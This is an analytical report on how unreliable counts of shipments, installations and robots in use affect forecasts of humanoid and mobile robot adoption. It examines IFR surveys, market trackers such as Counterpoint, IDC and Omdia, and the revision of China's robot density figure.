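# Forecasting the spread of humanoid and mobile robots from unreliable deployment data

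## What gets counted when robots are counted

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that senses and acts through a physical machine. Its main forms here are humanoid robots, which are built roughly like a human body, and mobile robots, which travel under their own control through warehouses, hospitals and streets. Forecasts of how fast these machines will spread have to start from counts of the ones already sold or working, and these counts differ. *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026), by the market research firm Counterpoint, put worldwide humanoid shipments above 22,000 for the first half of 2026, and the market shares it gives for each maker imply about 22,500. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) reported a Chinese industry committee's count of more than 40,000 for the same six months, from China alone.

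Both figures could be true. The two counters may define "humanoid" differently, or they may have counted robots at different stages between the factory and the customer's site. One may also have relied on sellers who had reason to exaggerate.

### From order to useful work

A customer places an order. The maker builds the robot (production) and sends it out (shipment), and the customer receives it (delivery). Someone sets it up at the work site (installation), after which it may run regularly (active use). Most economic questions ultimately depend on how many hours of useful work it does. A journalist can describe a number from any of these stages as "robots deployed". The invented figures below follow one year's orders for an imaginary model.

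| Stage | Robots | What happened to the others |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered | 10,000 | |
| Produced | 8,000 | 2,000 orders fell through or await production |
| Shipped | 7,000 | 1,000 sit in the maker's warehouse or its own laboratories |
| Delivered | 6,500 | 500 are in transit or with distributors |
| Installed | 5,000 | 1,500 are still in their crates |
| In daily use | 3,000 | 2,000 are broken, idle, or come out only for visitors |

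Suppose each of the 3,000 robots works four useful hours a day at half a person's speed. The fleet then replaces 6,000 hours of human labour a day, or 750 eight-hour shifts. A press release about 10,000 robots and a labour economist's estimate of 750 jobs' worth of work could both be accurate.

Unitree, one of the two largest Chinese humanoid makers, said it produced more than 6,500 units in 2025 and shipped more than 5,500, according to Caixin Global's *Unitree Defends Robot Sales as Rival Claims Market Crown* (2026). The company specified that the lower number covers only humanoids delivered to end customers and excludes unfilled orders. The remaining machines, roughly 1,000, did not necessarily fail to sell, because delays between stages also create gaps in a growing market. For example, if shipments double every year and each robot is installed six months after it ships, a year's installations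 come to about 71% of its shipments, even if every robot arrives and works.

Counters also switch from one stage to another without saying so. Counterpoint titled its release on the 2025 total *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*. In a later release, it forecast 50,000 *shipments* for 2026 and called this growth of 210%, which implies about 16,100 shipments in 2025. Counterpoint seems to have counted the same robots as installations in one release and shipments in the other. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body and oldest source of statistics, deliberately uses different stages for different machines. It asks suppliers of industrial robots for installations, and suppliers of service robots for units sold plus the size of their rental fleets.

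Much less is known about how many robots end up in productive use, though there are hints. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) reports a finding by IDC, another market research firm, that about 69% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went to laboratories, classrooms, exhibition stages and government data centres, down from 83.8% a year earlier. Counterpoint Research put manufacturing at 13% of shipments in that half-year and warehousing and logistics at 5%, together about 4,000 robots. Susanne Bieller, IFR's secretary general, said in Reuters' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026) that carmakers were piloting single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers of humanoids in their plants. She added that many of the humanoids sold in 2025 did no productive work, because the buyers were research institutions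 or companies that wanted data for training AI models. A robot in a data-collection centre is hard to classify in any count of "use", because it may run all day but produce only recordings of its own movements.

### Stock and flow

Orders, shipments and installations are flows, amounts per year or per quarter. The number of robots in operation on a given date is a stock. One line of arithmetic connects them:

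stock this year = stock last year + installations − retirements

IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports that the operational stock of industrial robots, the arms that weld and lift in factories, rose 9% to 5 million in 2025, with a little over 600,000 installed during the year. The stock therefore grew by about 410,000, from about 4.59 million, which implies that some 190,000 robots left service, give or take a few tens of thousands for rounding. IFR estimates the stock instead of counting it, so the retirement figure reflects IFR's assumptions, not observed retirements.

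Confusing a stock with a flow causes a larger error in an old market than in a young one. The stock of industrial robots is about eight times the yearly flow. Where shipments double every year, the stock can be at most about twice the yearly flow, because this year's shipments exceed those of all earlier years together. The same confusion can arise with rental fleets. IFR's *Executive Summary World Robotics 2025* (2025) lists more than 199,000 professional service robots sold in 2024 and, separately, a rental fleet that grew by 31% to more than 24,000. The fleet is a stock, and it gained only about 5,700 robots during the year. Adding the whole fleet to sales each year would count most of its robots repeatedly.

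A forecast means little unless it specifies its unit, region, date and counting rule. IFR's outlook for industrial robots specifies all four, forecasting 655,000 installations worldwide in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029 under a published definition. Humanoid forecasts are often less specific. Counterpoint's forecast of 100,000 humanoids by 2027 refers to cumulative installations, whereas IDC's figures for 2030 refer to shipments in that year alone.

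Regional counts can also confuse robots made by Chinese companies with robots bought in China. In IDC's data for the first half of 2026, Chinese makers supplied 95% of the world's humanoids, and Chinese customers bought about 78%. TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) describes China as "shipping" more than 19,000 robots, but that figure counts purchases by Chinese customers. The number for Chinese makers would be close to 24,000. A reader who compared TechNode's figure with the industry committee's 40,000 would probably be comparing purchases in China with sales by Chinese companies.

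### Which machines qualify

Robot statistics distinguish industrial robots from service robots. An industrial robot is a reprogrammable arm or similar manipulator with at least three axes of movement, for use in industrial automation. A service robot does useful tasks for people or equipment but falls outside that definition, and statisticians divide service robots into professional and consumer machines. Most mobile robots count as service robots even when they work in a factory, because a cart that carries boxes has no arm. "Humanoid" describes a robot's shape, so humanoids can fall into any of these categories.

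The categories differ greatly in size. IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) reports almost 250,000 professional service robots (117,500 of them for transport and logistics) and 34.2 million consumer robots (mostly household machines), compared with the 600,000 industrial robots of 2025. It reports only about 7,000 humanoids. A headline about "robots" can refer to any of these categories, and a forecast for humanoids will be wrong if it takes its starting point or growth rate from another category.

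Wheeled robots are the most visible borderline case. IFR's questionnaire for makers, the *Humanoid Robot Survey*, requires a human-like torso, arms, human-like perception and mobility by "legs or wheels". Counterpoint's ranking credits about 5% of world shipments to Galbot, a maker whose recent models include a two-armed machine on a wheeled base. A count limited to legged robots would exclude such machines. Müller, Jurkat and colleagues (2025) explain in *World Robotics 2025* that when a mobile platform carries a robot arm, IFR counts two robots, the arm as industrial and the platform as service. A two-armed torso on a wheeled base is similar enough that it could also be classified that way.

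Size probably affects the totals more. IFR's published figure of 7,000 covers only humanoids taller than 140 cm, while IDC's total for the same year was around 18,000. CGTN (2026) reported that IDC credited roughly 5,200 humanoids to AgiBot, the market leader, and that 1,300 of them were full-size. If three quarters of the leading maker's output is smaller than full size, a height rule alone can explain a large part of the difference between the two totals. It may not explain all of it, since IFR also leaves out consumer and military humanoids.

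Under the international vocabulary standard that IFR follows, a manipulator under a person's remote control is a "robotic device", not a robot, although Müller and colleagues note that IFR counts such devices in some classes, including firefighting and surgery. IFR requires humanoids to operate autonomously, yet it also reports that most current applications often need human teleoperation. Many machines in the count must therefore be autonomous for part of the day and under a person's control for the rest. This matters little for forecasting component demand but a great deal for forecasting labour, because remote operators are still workers.

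IFR counts rental robots by the number available in a supplier's fleet, whether or not anyone has hired them that week. Counterpoint says AgiBot's small X2 is widely used in China's rental market for entertainment. One such robot might perform at thirty events in a year, so a survey of customers could count thirty users for a single robot shipped.

### Errors in the level and errors in the growth rate

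Some errors in these counts are random, such as when a clerk enters a robot in the wrong quarter, or an analyst guesses one small maker's sales slightly too high and another's slightly too low. Random errors fall on both sides of the true value, so averaging many reports reduces them. Reporting bias is systematic, and averaging doesn't remove it. If ten makers each overstate their sales by a fifth, the average of their reports is also a fifth too high. Bias can also make counts too low, as in IFR's service-robot figures, which cover only the suppliers in its sample and which IFR describes as a minimum. Averaging 22,500 and 40,000 would be reasonable if both were noisy estimates of the same quantity, but makes little sense if one includes machines or stages that the other leaves out.

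The disputed counts, 22,500 and 40,000, differ by a factor of about 1.8. If shipments double every year, they grow 1.8-fold in 0.85 years, so a forecast that starts from the lower count reaches any given milestone about ten months later than one that starts from the higher count. In general, the delay is the doubling time multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the counts. The delay is the same whether the milestone is 100,000 robots or 10 million, but it is longer when growth is slower. If shipments double only every two years, it is about twenty months.

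An error in the growth rate behaves differently, because it compounds.

| Years ahead | Growth if shipments double yearly | Growth if they double every two years | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2-fold | 1.4-fold | 1.4 |
| 2 | 4-fold | 2-fold | 2 |
| 5 | 32-fold | 5.7-fold | 5.7 |
| 10 | 1,024-fold | 32-fold | 32 |

In a one-year forecast, the 1.8-fold disagreement about today's count matters more than uncertainty about the growth rate. The growth rate becomes more important late in the second year, and by the tenth it matters far more. From IDC's 18,000 humanoids in 2025, doubling every two years leads to about 576,000 a year in 2035, slightly fewer than the industrial robots that factories installed in 2025. Doubling every year leads to about 18 million, a thousandfold increase that would take twenty years at the slower rate. It would take about seventy years if humanoids grew only as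 fast as the industrial stock has lately, doubling in about seven years. Even a small error in the growth rate has a large effect over a decade, since growth of 1.8-fold a year instead of 2-fold makes the ten-year total almost three times lower.

Errors in counts can also cause errors in growth rates, which are calculated from counts. A counter who overstates every year by 1.8-fold still gets the growth right because the bias cancels out, but if a counter is accurate one year and 1.8-fold too high the next, a true doubling looks like 3.6-fold growth. The gap between trackers already changes from year to year. IDC and Counterpoint differ by only about a tenth on shipments in the first half of 2026, but IDC reports growth of more than fivefold from a year earlier and Counterpoint just under fourfold. After three more years at those rates, their counts would differ by about 2.6-fold.

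Such rates are unlikely to last, because new technologies usually spread along an S-shaped curve. Adoption starts slowly, speeds up as prices fall and buyers see others succeed, then slows as the number of units approaches a ceiling, where nearly everyone who would want the technology has it. The early part of an S-curve looks almost the same as endless doubling, so two or three years of humanoid data contain very little information about where the ceiling is or when growth will slow.

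One reason to prefer a range to a point forecast is that a point forecast doesn't show how far off it might be. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (April 2026) forecast more than 510,000 humanoid shipments in 2030. By late September, TechNode reported, IDC had raised that to more than 750,000, an increase of nearly half in five months. A range with odds attached, such as an 80% chance that shipments will fall between two stated numbers, would have helped readers judge in April whether a revision of that size should surprise them. Such ranges have to widen quickly as forecasts look further ahead. A forecaster who thinks doubling could take anywhere from one year to two already needs an almost six-fold range at five years. Including the 1.8-fold dispute over today's count widens it to about ten-fold.

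## The robotics federation's supplier surveys

IFR has compiled robot statistics for three decades, and many reports on automation start from its numbers. It now runs separate surveys for industrial robots, service robots and humanoids. The industrial survey is close to a census. The service survey reaches fewer than a third of the producers IFR knows about. The humanoid survey began in 2026 and has so far produced a single worldwide total.

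### Counting industrial robots

Most large makers of industrial robots report their installations to IFR every year by country, customer industry and application. IFR requires its members to report, while other makers do so voluntarily. National associations also collect figures on their own markets. Müller and colleagues explain that IFR uses these figures to check the makers' reports and to fill in missing data for companies that don't report directly. They say the data cover almost all suppliers worldwide.

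China is a partial exception. The Chinese Robot Industry Alliance supplies figures for Chinese makers, but legal restrictions allow it to report only on its members. A Chinese maker that stays outside the alliance and doesn't answer IFR directly can therefore be missing from IFR's count. IFR's totals for 2025 depend heavily on China.

| Market | Industrial robots installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
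|---|---|---|
| World | just over 600,000 | +11% |
| China | 354,000 | +20% |
| United States | almost 38,500 | +12% |
| Japan | 36,219 | −19% |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% |
| Germany | under 25,000 | −8% |
| India | almost 10,500 | +15% |

Chinese factories installed almost 60,000 more robots than in 2024, accounting for nearly all of the world's increase. Installations in all other countries combined stayed at about 247,000 in both years. Chinese makers supplied 195,000 of the robots installed in China, nearly a third of the world total. If the survey misses some of these makers, the world figure is too low. If more of them join the alliance, the figure could rise even if factories buy no more robots than before.

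IFR asks for installations but accepts shipments, because many makers don't know where their robots end up. A maker may sell a robot to a system integrator, a company that builds complete production lines, and the integrator may spend months on a line and then export it. The robot is then counted in the wrong country and possibly in the wrong year. Resellers are even harder to track, since they can hold robots in stock or export them without telling the maker. Müller and colleagues note that IFR can hardly verify what integrators report about final destinations. These errors matter more for a national forecast than for the world total, because a robot missing from one country is counted in another. They also carry over into every national figure that IFR calculates from installations.

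Confidentiality rules distort the detailed tables. IFR doesn't publish a number that comes from fewer than four companies, because a reader could work out what one of them sold. If only three companies supply robots for metal casting in some country, IFR moves those robots to a broader "unspecified" class and prints a zero for metal casting. For small markets, it may publish the breakdown only for a group of countries, such as Australia and New Zealand.

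This makes it harder to spot a new use of robots early, since new uses usually start with few suppliers. Suppose three companies sell 500 robots a year for a new task, then a fourth enters and sells ten. The published figure could jump from zero to 510. A forecaster who relied on that figure would mistake 2% growth for explosive growth.

Corrections to the installation totals are usually small. In June 2026, IFR's *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026) gave a preliminary figure of 38,000 American installations for 2025, and the final figure in September was about 1% higher.

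### Twelve years of service

Nobody counts the industrial robots at work around the world, so IFR estimates the total. It uses the stock that Japan's robot association reports for Japan, and for every other country it adds up the installations of the past 12 years. This assumes that each robot works for exactly 12 years and then leaves service. Outside Japan, the stock at the end of 2025 is therefore the robots installed from 2014 to 2025, and the "retirements" of 2025 are the robots installed in 2013.

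The evidence for IFR's assumption that robots last 12 years is old and mixed. IFR and a United Nations commission examined it with major manufacturers in 2000 and concluded that the average life might be closer to 15 years. Tax write-off periods are much shorter, at five years in the United States and, in Germany, five in the car industry and six in mechanical engineering. Müller and colleagues think these periods are too short, because owners can refurbish robots, but they expect low-cost robots to last less than five years. They consider a full count of the robots in use infeasible for the foreseeable future, so IFR is keeping the 12-year rule until further notice.

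The choice has a large effect on the total. If installations have grown at a steady yearly rate g and reached I in the latest year, and every robot lasts L years, then

stock = I × (1 − (1 + g)^−L) ÷ (1 − (1 + g)^−1)

With 600,000 installations in the latest year and 7% yearly growth, the formula gives these stocks:

| Assumed service life | Stock |
|---|---|
| 5 years | 2.6 million |
| 8 years | 3.8 million |
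| 12 years | 5.1 million |
| 15 years | 5.8 million |

The 12-year result is close to IFR's own estimate. Scheuter's *Foreword* (2025) to the 2025 edition gives a stock of 4,663,773 for the end of 2024. Growth of 9% would bring that to about 5.08 million, so IFR probably rounded down to its headline five million. The rounding matters because a stock of 5.08 million implies that about 180,000 robots left the estimated stock in 2025, while a stock of exactly five million implies about 264,000.

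Economists often assume instead that a fixed share of machines wears out each year. If a tenth left service every year, the same installations would give a stock of 3.8 million robots, a quarter below the 12-year figure.

As long as installations grow steadily, the stock grows at the same 7% a year whatever the service life, so a wrong assumption about service life affects only the estimated size of the stock. In a slow-growing market, that error can still shift a forecast by years. At 7% growth, the stock takes about six years to grow from 3.8 million robots to 5.8 million.

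If a fifth of each year's installations were cheap models that lasted five years, the stock would be 4.6 million, about a tenth lower than the estimate based on the 12-year rule. If the share of cheap models were rising, IFR's method would also overstate the growth of the stock, because it would keep counting robots that owners had already scrapped.

Humanoids may wear out much faster than welding arms. A welding arm is bolted to the floor and repeats a few movements, whereas a humanoid carries its own battery, has many more joints and can fall over. Owners may also replace a working humanoid because the next model can do more. Most of the humanoids ever sold are probably less than two years old, so no one has a long service record.

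Uncertainty about service life hardly affects the count for now. If shipments double every year, the number of working robots is 1.75 times the latest year's shipments when robots last three years, and 2 times when they last twelve. Service life matters much more once growth stops. If shipments levelled off at a million humanoids a year, there would eventually be three million working robots with a three-year life and twelve million with a twelve-year life. Forecasting the number of humanoids in 2040 therefore requires an assumption about durability, which makes little difference to a forecast for 2027.

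### The revision of China's robot density

Robot density is the number of industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees. The IFR takes the employment figures from other sources, so the ratio can be badly wrong even when the robot count is sound.

In November 2024, IFR's *Global Robot Density in Factories Doubled in Seven Years* (2024) put China at 470 robots per 10,000 employees for 2023, third in the world behind South Korea and Singapore and ahead of Germany and Japan. Scheuter's foreword to the edition IFR published the following September gave a figure of 567 for 2024. On 8 April 2026, IFR revised the 2024 figure to 166, which placed China 22nd, and attributed the change to updated labour market data from China's National Bureau of Statistics. IFR still put China's stock at around two million robots.

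Dividing the robots by the density recovers the workforce that IFR must have used each time.

| China's density | Published | Robots | Implied manufacturing workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 470, for 2023 | November 2024 | 1.76 million | 37 million |
| 567, for 2024 | September 2025 | 2.03 million | 36 million |
| 166, for 2024 | April 2026 | 2.03 million | 122 million |

Amelia Michael made this calculation before the revision, in *China's Robot Density is Overstated*. Her post uses 2024 figures for Japan, so she probably wrote it between late September 2025 and early April 2026. She used IFR's public numbers because the full reports are behind a paywall. The division gave 12.9 million workers for the United States, which matched official employment data, and 10.1 million for Japan, close to an OECD estimate of 10.5 million. For China it gave 37 million, a number IFR's president had also quoted.

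Michael found a likely source in China's statistical yearbook, which listed 35,778,000 manufacturing employees in "urban non-private units" in 2023. That category dates from the command economy and leaves out private and rural companies, where most of China's factory workers now are. The country's 2023 economic census counted 105 million manufacturing employees, plus 18 million self-employed. Scheuter's figures support this explanation, because China's 43.5% share of the world stock and the density of 567 imply 35.8 million workers, which matches the yearbook's number after rounding.

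Michael estimated China's robot density at 167, based on 105 million employees. When IFR published a figure of 166, she noted the similarity in an update. The match is partly a coincidence, because her estimate is for 2023 and IFR's is for 2024, when China had about 270,000 more robots. IFR's new figure implies about 122 million workers, close to the census total with the self-employed included. Without the self-employed, China's density for 2024 would be about 193. Both densities are well below the American figure of 307.

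The revision also lowered the world average for 2024 from 177 to 132. The implied world workforce rose by about 90 million, with China accounting for about 86 million of the increase. In November 2026, IFR's *Press Releases* (2026) announced a "new peak" of 152 for the world, although two years earlier IFR had published 162 for 2023. A reader who compared the figures as first published would conclude that factories had become less automated.

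Further changes to the employment data seem likely. The world average robot density rose 15%, from 132 to 152, while the stock of robots rose only 9%. South Korea's density fell from 1,220 to 1,066, which implies at least 14% more workers unless its stock of robots shrank. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that employment data arrive late and that IFR often has to use preliminary or estimated numbers and correct them later.

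Demaitre (2026), in *IFR reports robot density increase across Europe, Asia, and the Americas*, quoted Aaron Prather of the standards organisation ASTM International, who welcomed the corrected data and said it would force people to rethink their view of China as a robot power. Jeff Burnstein, president of the North American robotics association, expected China to advance quickly from its lower position.

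For forecasters, this mainly affects the estimated ceiling on adoption. With a density of 567 robots per 10,000 workers, China had already overtaken Germany's 449, and its market could look nearly full. If the density is instead 166, with 122 million workers, China would need about 5.5 million robots to match Germany, which is 2.7 times its present stock and more than the world has today. A forecaster who had used the 567 figure to set the ceiling would have expected Chinese growth to slow far too early.

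Outsiders can't easily find mistakes of this kind, because only IFR's statistical staff can see company-level data and the detailed reports cost money. Anne Jurkat, who assessed the database with academic co-authors, now manages the service robot survey, according to IFR. Her expertise presumably helps the survey, but one of the people best placed to criticise IFR's methods now works there.

### Service robots: a sample with a changing membership

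IFR knew of 944 service robot producers when it prepared the 2025 edition. It obtained data on 294 of them, of which 243 had made sales and 51 had not yet sold anything. Some of the data came from questionnaires, and IFR's staff gathered the rest from annual reports and other public sources. Müller and colleagues warn that the totals are a minimum, because IFR does not scale them up to the whole industry.

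Scaling up the survey's sales total by the number of companies would be a mistake. The 2025 edition covers 215 of 684 known producers of professional service robots, so multiplying their 199,000 sales by 684/215 gives about 630,000. But many of the missing companies may have no product to sell, and large companies with public accounts are easier to include than small private ones. The sample matches the industry fairly well by region, usually to within four percentage points, but this is little evidence that it matches by company size. Omitting one large maker would affect the total more than omitting a hundred start-ups.

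The companies in the sample also change from one edition to the next. Müller and colleagues strongly discourage building a time series from different editions, and IFR repeated the warning in its press release on 2024 sales. Yet IFR's press releases lead with growth rates, including the 24% rise in professional service robots in 2025, and it is unclear what IFR is comparing.

For the 2025 edition, IFR asked each company for its sales in both 2023 and 2024, so it could calculate growth from the same group of companies. Readers can use the published numbers to check whether IFR instead compared totals from different editions. If it did, dividing a year's sales by one plus the stated growth rate should give the previous edition's figure.

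| Edition | Type of robot | Sales in latest year | Stated growth | Implied sales a year earlier | Previous edition's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Professional | 205,000 | 30% | 158,000 | 158,000 |
| 2025 | Professional | 199,000 | 9% | 183,000 | 205,000 |
| 2026 | Professional | almost 250,000 | 24% | about 200,000 | 199,000 |
| 2026 | Consumer | 34.2 million | 37% | 25 million | 20 million |

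IFR reported growth of 9% for 2024, although its new total was 3% lower than the 205,000 in IFR's *Sales of Service Robots up 30% Worldwide* (2024). The mismatch is even clearer for consumer robots in the 2026 edition, where comparing totals across editions would have given growth of about 71%. In both cases IFR must have used a new figure for the earlier year.

The 30% growth in the 2024 edition fits either method, because the earlier figure it implies equals the 158,000 in IFR's *Staff Shortage Boosts Service Robots* (2023). The 24% growth for 2025 also fits either method on its own. But IFR published it alongside the 37% for consumer robots, which cannot come from comparing editions, so the 24% very probably comes from a like-for-like comparison too.

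Even a like-for-like rate describes only the companies in the sample. A company that went bankrupt during 2025 is unlikely to fill in a questionnaire in 2026, so its 2024 sales would be missing from the base, making growth look faster than it was. Fast-growing companies may also be more willing to respond than those with bad news, although IFR's use of annual reports should reduce that effect.

Multiplying the stated growth rates for 2023, 2024 and 2025 gives a rise of about 76% in three years, or 21% a year. Comparing the 158,000 robots of 2022 with the 250,000 of 2025 gives a rise of 58%, or under 17% a year. Over ten years, the higher rate produces a market about 1.4 times as large as the lower rate does. The stated growth rates are the better guide because each appears to come from a single group of companies, but the lower rate shows how uncertain the trend is.

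IFR's definitions can also create apparent growth. IFR classes a warehouse vehicle that finds its own way as a mobile robot, but one that follows markers on the floor as a "robotic device". When a warehouse replaces a hundred marker-following vehicles with a hundred that find their own way, robot sales rise by a hundred although the fleet stays the same size. IFR also leaves out military robots, self-driving passenger vehicles and most drones, so a forecast of "mobile robots" that includes robotaxis cannot start from these figures.

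IFR counts an arm on a mobile base twice, once as an industrial robot and once as a service robot. If a factory buys 100 such machines, adding the industrial and service totals gives 200 robots. The two parts are also recorded differently, because the arm stays in the estimated industrial stock for 12 years, while the base appears only once, as a sale.

A fixed arm in a service job, such as a robot bartender, also appears in both surveys. Since the survey of 2024 data, the IFR has put these arms in separate classes so that analysts can remove the overlap. Before then, they were part of a general "other" class, which makes earlier years hard to correct.

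### The first humanoid survey

IFR invited humanoid makers to report their 2025 sales by 9 March 2026. Nine days after the deadline, IFR (2026) was still asking for submissions to all three of its surveys. Makers that took part would receive the results free. IFR also told them its statistics would help with their marketing and in negotiations with investors and lenders, and promised never to rank companies.

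That promise removes one reason to exaggerate, since no maker can use the survey to claim first place. But every company trying to raise money still benefits from a large total. IFR can compare reports with data from national associations, but it has much less experience checking humanoid makers than checking established suppliers of industrial arms.

IFR's survey counted about 7,000 full-size humanoids sold in 2025, using a definition that includes wheeled machines. Neither IFR nor Reuters, which saw the data before publication, said how many manufacturers the figure was based on, so outsiders can't tell whether it is close to a full count or, like the service robot totals, a minimum.

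IDC's figures for AgiBot allow a rough check of IFR's total. The 1,300 full-size humanoids that IDC credited to AgiBot would be 19% of IFR's total, whereas AgiBot's share of IDC's count for all sizes was about 29%. IFR's total is plausible if AgiBot sells relatively many small robots, since its share of full-size machines should then be lower. But the check can't rule out a moderate undercount, because AgiBot's true share of the full-size market is unknown.

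The purpose of these robots is also unclear. IFR described the 7,000 as intended for commercial and professional applications beyond research and entertainment, which seems to conflict with Bieller's remark that many of the year's buyers were research institutions or data collectors. Both statements can be true if IFR classifies robots by the work their makers designed them for, regardless of who buys them. In that case, the 7,000 includes many robots that have yet to do any commercial work, and would be a poor basis for forecasting how much labour robots will replace.

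IFR's confidentiality rule may limit the detail it can add. If fewer than four makers sell humanoids for a particular task or in a particular country, IFR will have to merge or withhold the figure. In a young market, that could hide the numbers forecasters most want, such as how many humanoids work in car factories.

A single year's total also gives no growth rate. If IFR publishes a figure for 2026, comparing it with the 7,000 could overstate growth, because the entire output of a large maker that ignored the first survey but answered the second would count as new sales. To avoid this, IFR would need both years' sales from the same makers, as it already asks of service robot companies.

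## Market research counts of humanoid robots

Market research firms publish estimates of humanoid robots shipped every quarter or half-year, which analysts call trackers. These include growth rates and a ranking of makers, so most news reports and many forecasts start from them instead of IFR's single total. The firms release the headline numbers free and sell the detailed data to subscribers.

Counterpoint and IDC have at least two competitors. TechNode's *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says* (2026) reported Omdia's count for 2025, and TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026) reported one by Smart Analytics Global (SAG), analyst Linda Sui's firm. Two Chinese industry bodies have also issued totals. Tao and Zhang reported the committee's total of 40,000, and ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments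 Surge in China* (2026) gave a lower one from the Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance. Counterpoint's newest count, for the third quarter of 2026, appeared on 4 December in DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026) and elsewhere.

| Counter | Period | Published | Count | Unit | Definition of a humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omdia | 2025 | January 2026 | about 13,000 | shipped, world | no public rule; the report covers "general-purpose embodied" robots |
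| Counterpoint | 2025 | January 2026 | about 16,000 | installed, world | no public rule; includes small and wheeled machines |
| IDC | 2025 | January 2026 | about 18,000 | shipped, world | any height, legs or wheels |
| SAG | first half of 2026 | August 2026 | about 19,100 | shipped, world | no public rule |
| Counterpoint | first half of 2026 | August 2026 | about 22,500 | shipped, world | as above |
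| IDC | first half of 2026 | September 2026 | nearly 25,000 | shipped, world | as above |
| Alliance | first half of 2026 | August 2026 | over 30,000 | shipped by Chinese makers | no public rule |
| Committee | first half of 2026 | August 2026 | over 40,000 | shipped, China | no public rule |
| Counterpoint | third quarter of 2026 | December 2026 | over 16,000 | shipped, world | as above |

The highest research-firm total is about 40% above the lowest for 2025 and about 30% above it for the first half of 2026. The two Chinese bodies' totals differ more from the research firms' totals than those differ from each other. Counterpoint's world total for the first nine months of 2026 is a little over 38,000, which is less than the committee's total for China in the first six months.

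### What the firms disclose

None of these counters has publicly explained how it reaches its total. Counterpoint's releases don't give the number of makers surveyed, a margin of error or a policy on revisions. Neither do IDC's public material or the press reports on Omdia, SAG and the two Chinese bodies. Firms that track electronics usually combine interviews with makers, checks with parts suppliers and company announcements. The humanoid trackers probably do the same, but only they, and perhaps their subscribers, know how much weight each source gets.

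IDC is the most open about which machines it counts. It forecasts wheeled humanoids and full-size two-legged ones as separate categories. According to 张's *IDC报告:2025年全球人形机器人出货量激增508%,智元领跑五大应用场景*, IDC's minimum height for "full-size" is 1.5 metres. IFR's is 1.4 metres, so a 145 cm robot is full-size under IFR's definition but not under IDC's. IDC also counts the small, cheap humanoids that makers have begun selling online to families (IT之家, *今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近2.5万台同比增长432.1%，中国独占1.9万台*, 2026). One such model, NOETIX's Bumi, is priced at under $1,600, according to Counterpoint Research. In a count of units, a child's companion robot at that price adds as much as a factory machine that costs fifty times more.

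Market counts may also differ in whether they include robots that makers keep for their own use. Morgan Stanley's forecast covers only external sales and excludes prototypes, pre-order trials and internal use, according to a news item from the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026). The trackers haven't said whether they follow the same rule, which matters for Tesla because it was still using its Optimus robots in-house in 2025. Counterpoint ranked Tesla fifth in the world that year with nearly 5% of installations, or close to 800 robots. Omdia put Tesla's total at a few hundred at most, according to *Chinese humanoid robots dominate the market with thousands shipped a year* (Chan, 2026), an Associated Press report.

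Revisions are hard to follow from outside, but IDC's revenue figures allow a rough check on whether it has changed its 2025 data. In January, according to CGTN, IDC put 2025 revenue at about $440 million, or roughly $24,000 per robot. In September, IDC put revenue for the first half of 2026 at more than $740 million, up 322.7% from a year earlier, which implies about $175 million for the first half of 2025. IDC's growth rate for units implies about 4,700 robots in that half-year, at $37,000 each. Subtracting these figures from the January totals leaves about 13,300 robots for the second half of 2025, at only $20,000 each. The average rose again to almost $30,000 in the first half of 2026.

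The average price could have changed that way if small, cheap models dominated sales in late 2025 and then made up a smaller share. But IDC says that consumer models were only starting to sell in 2026, which should have lowered the average price. IDC may instead have revised its 2025 figures between January and September. If so, its published 2025 total and 2026 growth rate come from different sets of data.

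### Unitree as a test of tracker error

Unitree reported more humanoids for 2025 than the trackers estimated. On 9 January 2026 AgiBot publicized Omdia's ranking, which credited AgiBot with 5,168 humanoids in 2025 (39% of the world total), Unitree with 4,200 and UBTECH, another Chinese maker, with 1,000. Counterpoint's shares, published five days later, imply about 5,100 for AgiBot and 4,300 for Unitree. On 22 January Unitree published its own figure of more than 5,500 and said it had not previously released any sales data for 2025. IDC's ranking, published the same week, also put Unitree second, behind AgiBot with 5,200.

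If Unitree's figure is right, Omdia's estimate was at least 24% too low and Counterpoint's at least 21% too low. Unitree had an obvious interest in a high number, but it later repeated the claim in the prospectus for its stock market listing, a document with legal consequences. China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026) cites the prospectus as saying that Unitree sold 5,632 humanoids from 2023 to 2025 and shipped more than 5,500 in 2025 alone. Omdia seems to have accepted the correction, since by June Chan was citing Omdia for more than 5,000 humanoids from each of the two companies.

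Adding the 1,300 robots missing from Omdia's count raises its world total by only about 10%, but Unitree's statement reversed the ranking of makers. Which company led in 2025 also depends on the definition. Unitree's 5,500 excludes its two-armed wheeled robots, and the company asked people not to add different types of robot together for comparison. AgiBot's numbers include wheeled robots. Gasgoo's *Annual Champion Changes Hands?* breaks down the first 5,000 robots AgiBot built, of which 1,412 belonged to the wheeled G series. That leaves about 3,600 on legs, so Unitree led by more than 50% among legged humanoids. Among full-size humanoids, AgiBot led with 1,300 by IDC's count.

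In August 2026, *Chinese humanoid robot makers hold 97% global shipments in H1* (Cheng, 2026) reported that AgiBot had overtaken Unitree "for the first time". Omdia and IDC had ranked AgiBot first seven months earlier, so SAG must have ranked the two companies differently.

For the first half of 2026, all three trackers ranked AgiBot first, but their counts of Unitree's humanoid shipments still differed by about 40%.

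| Tracker | AgiBot | Unitree | All other makers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAG | 8,400 | 5,900 | 4,800 | 19,100 |
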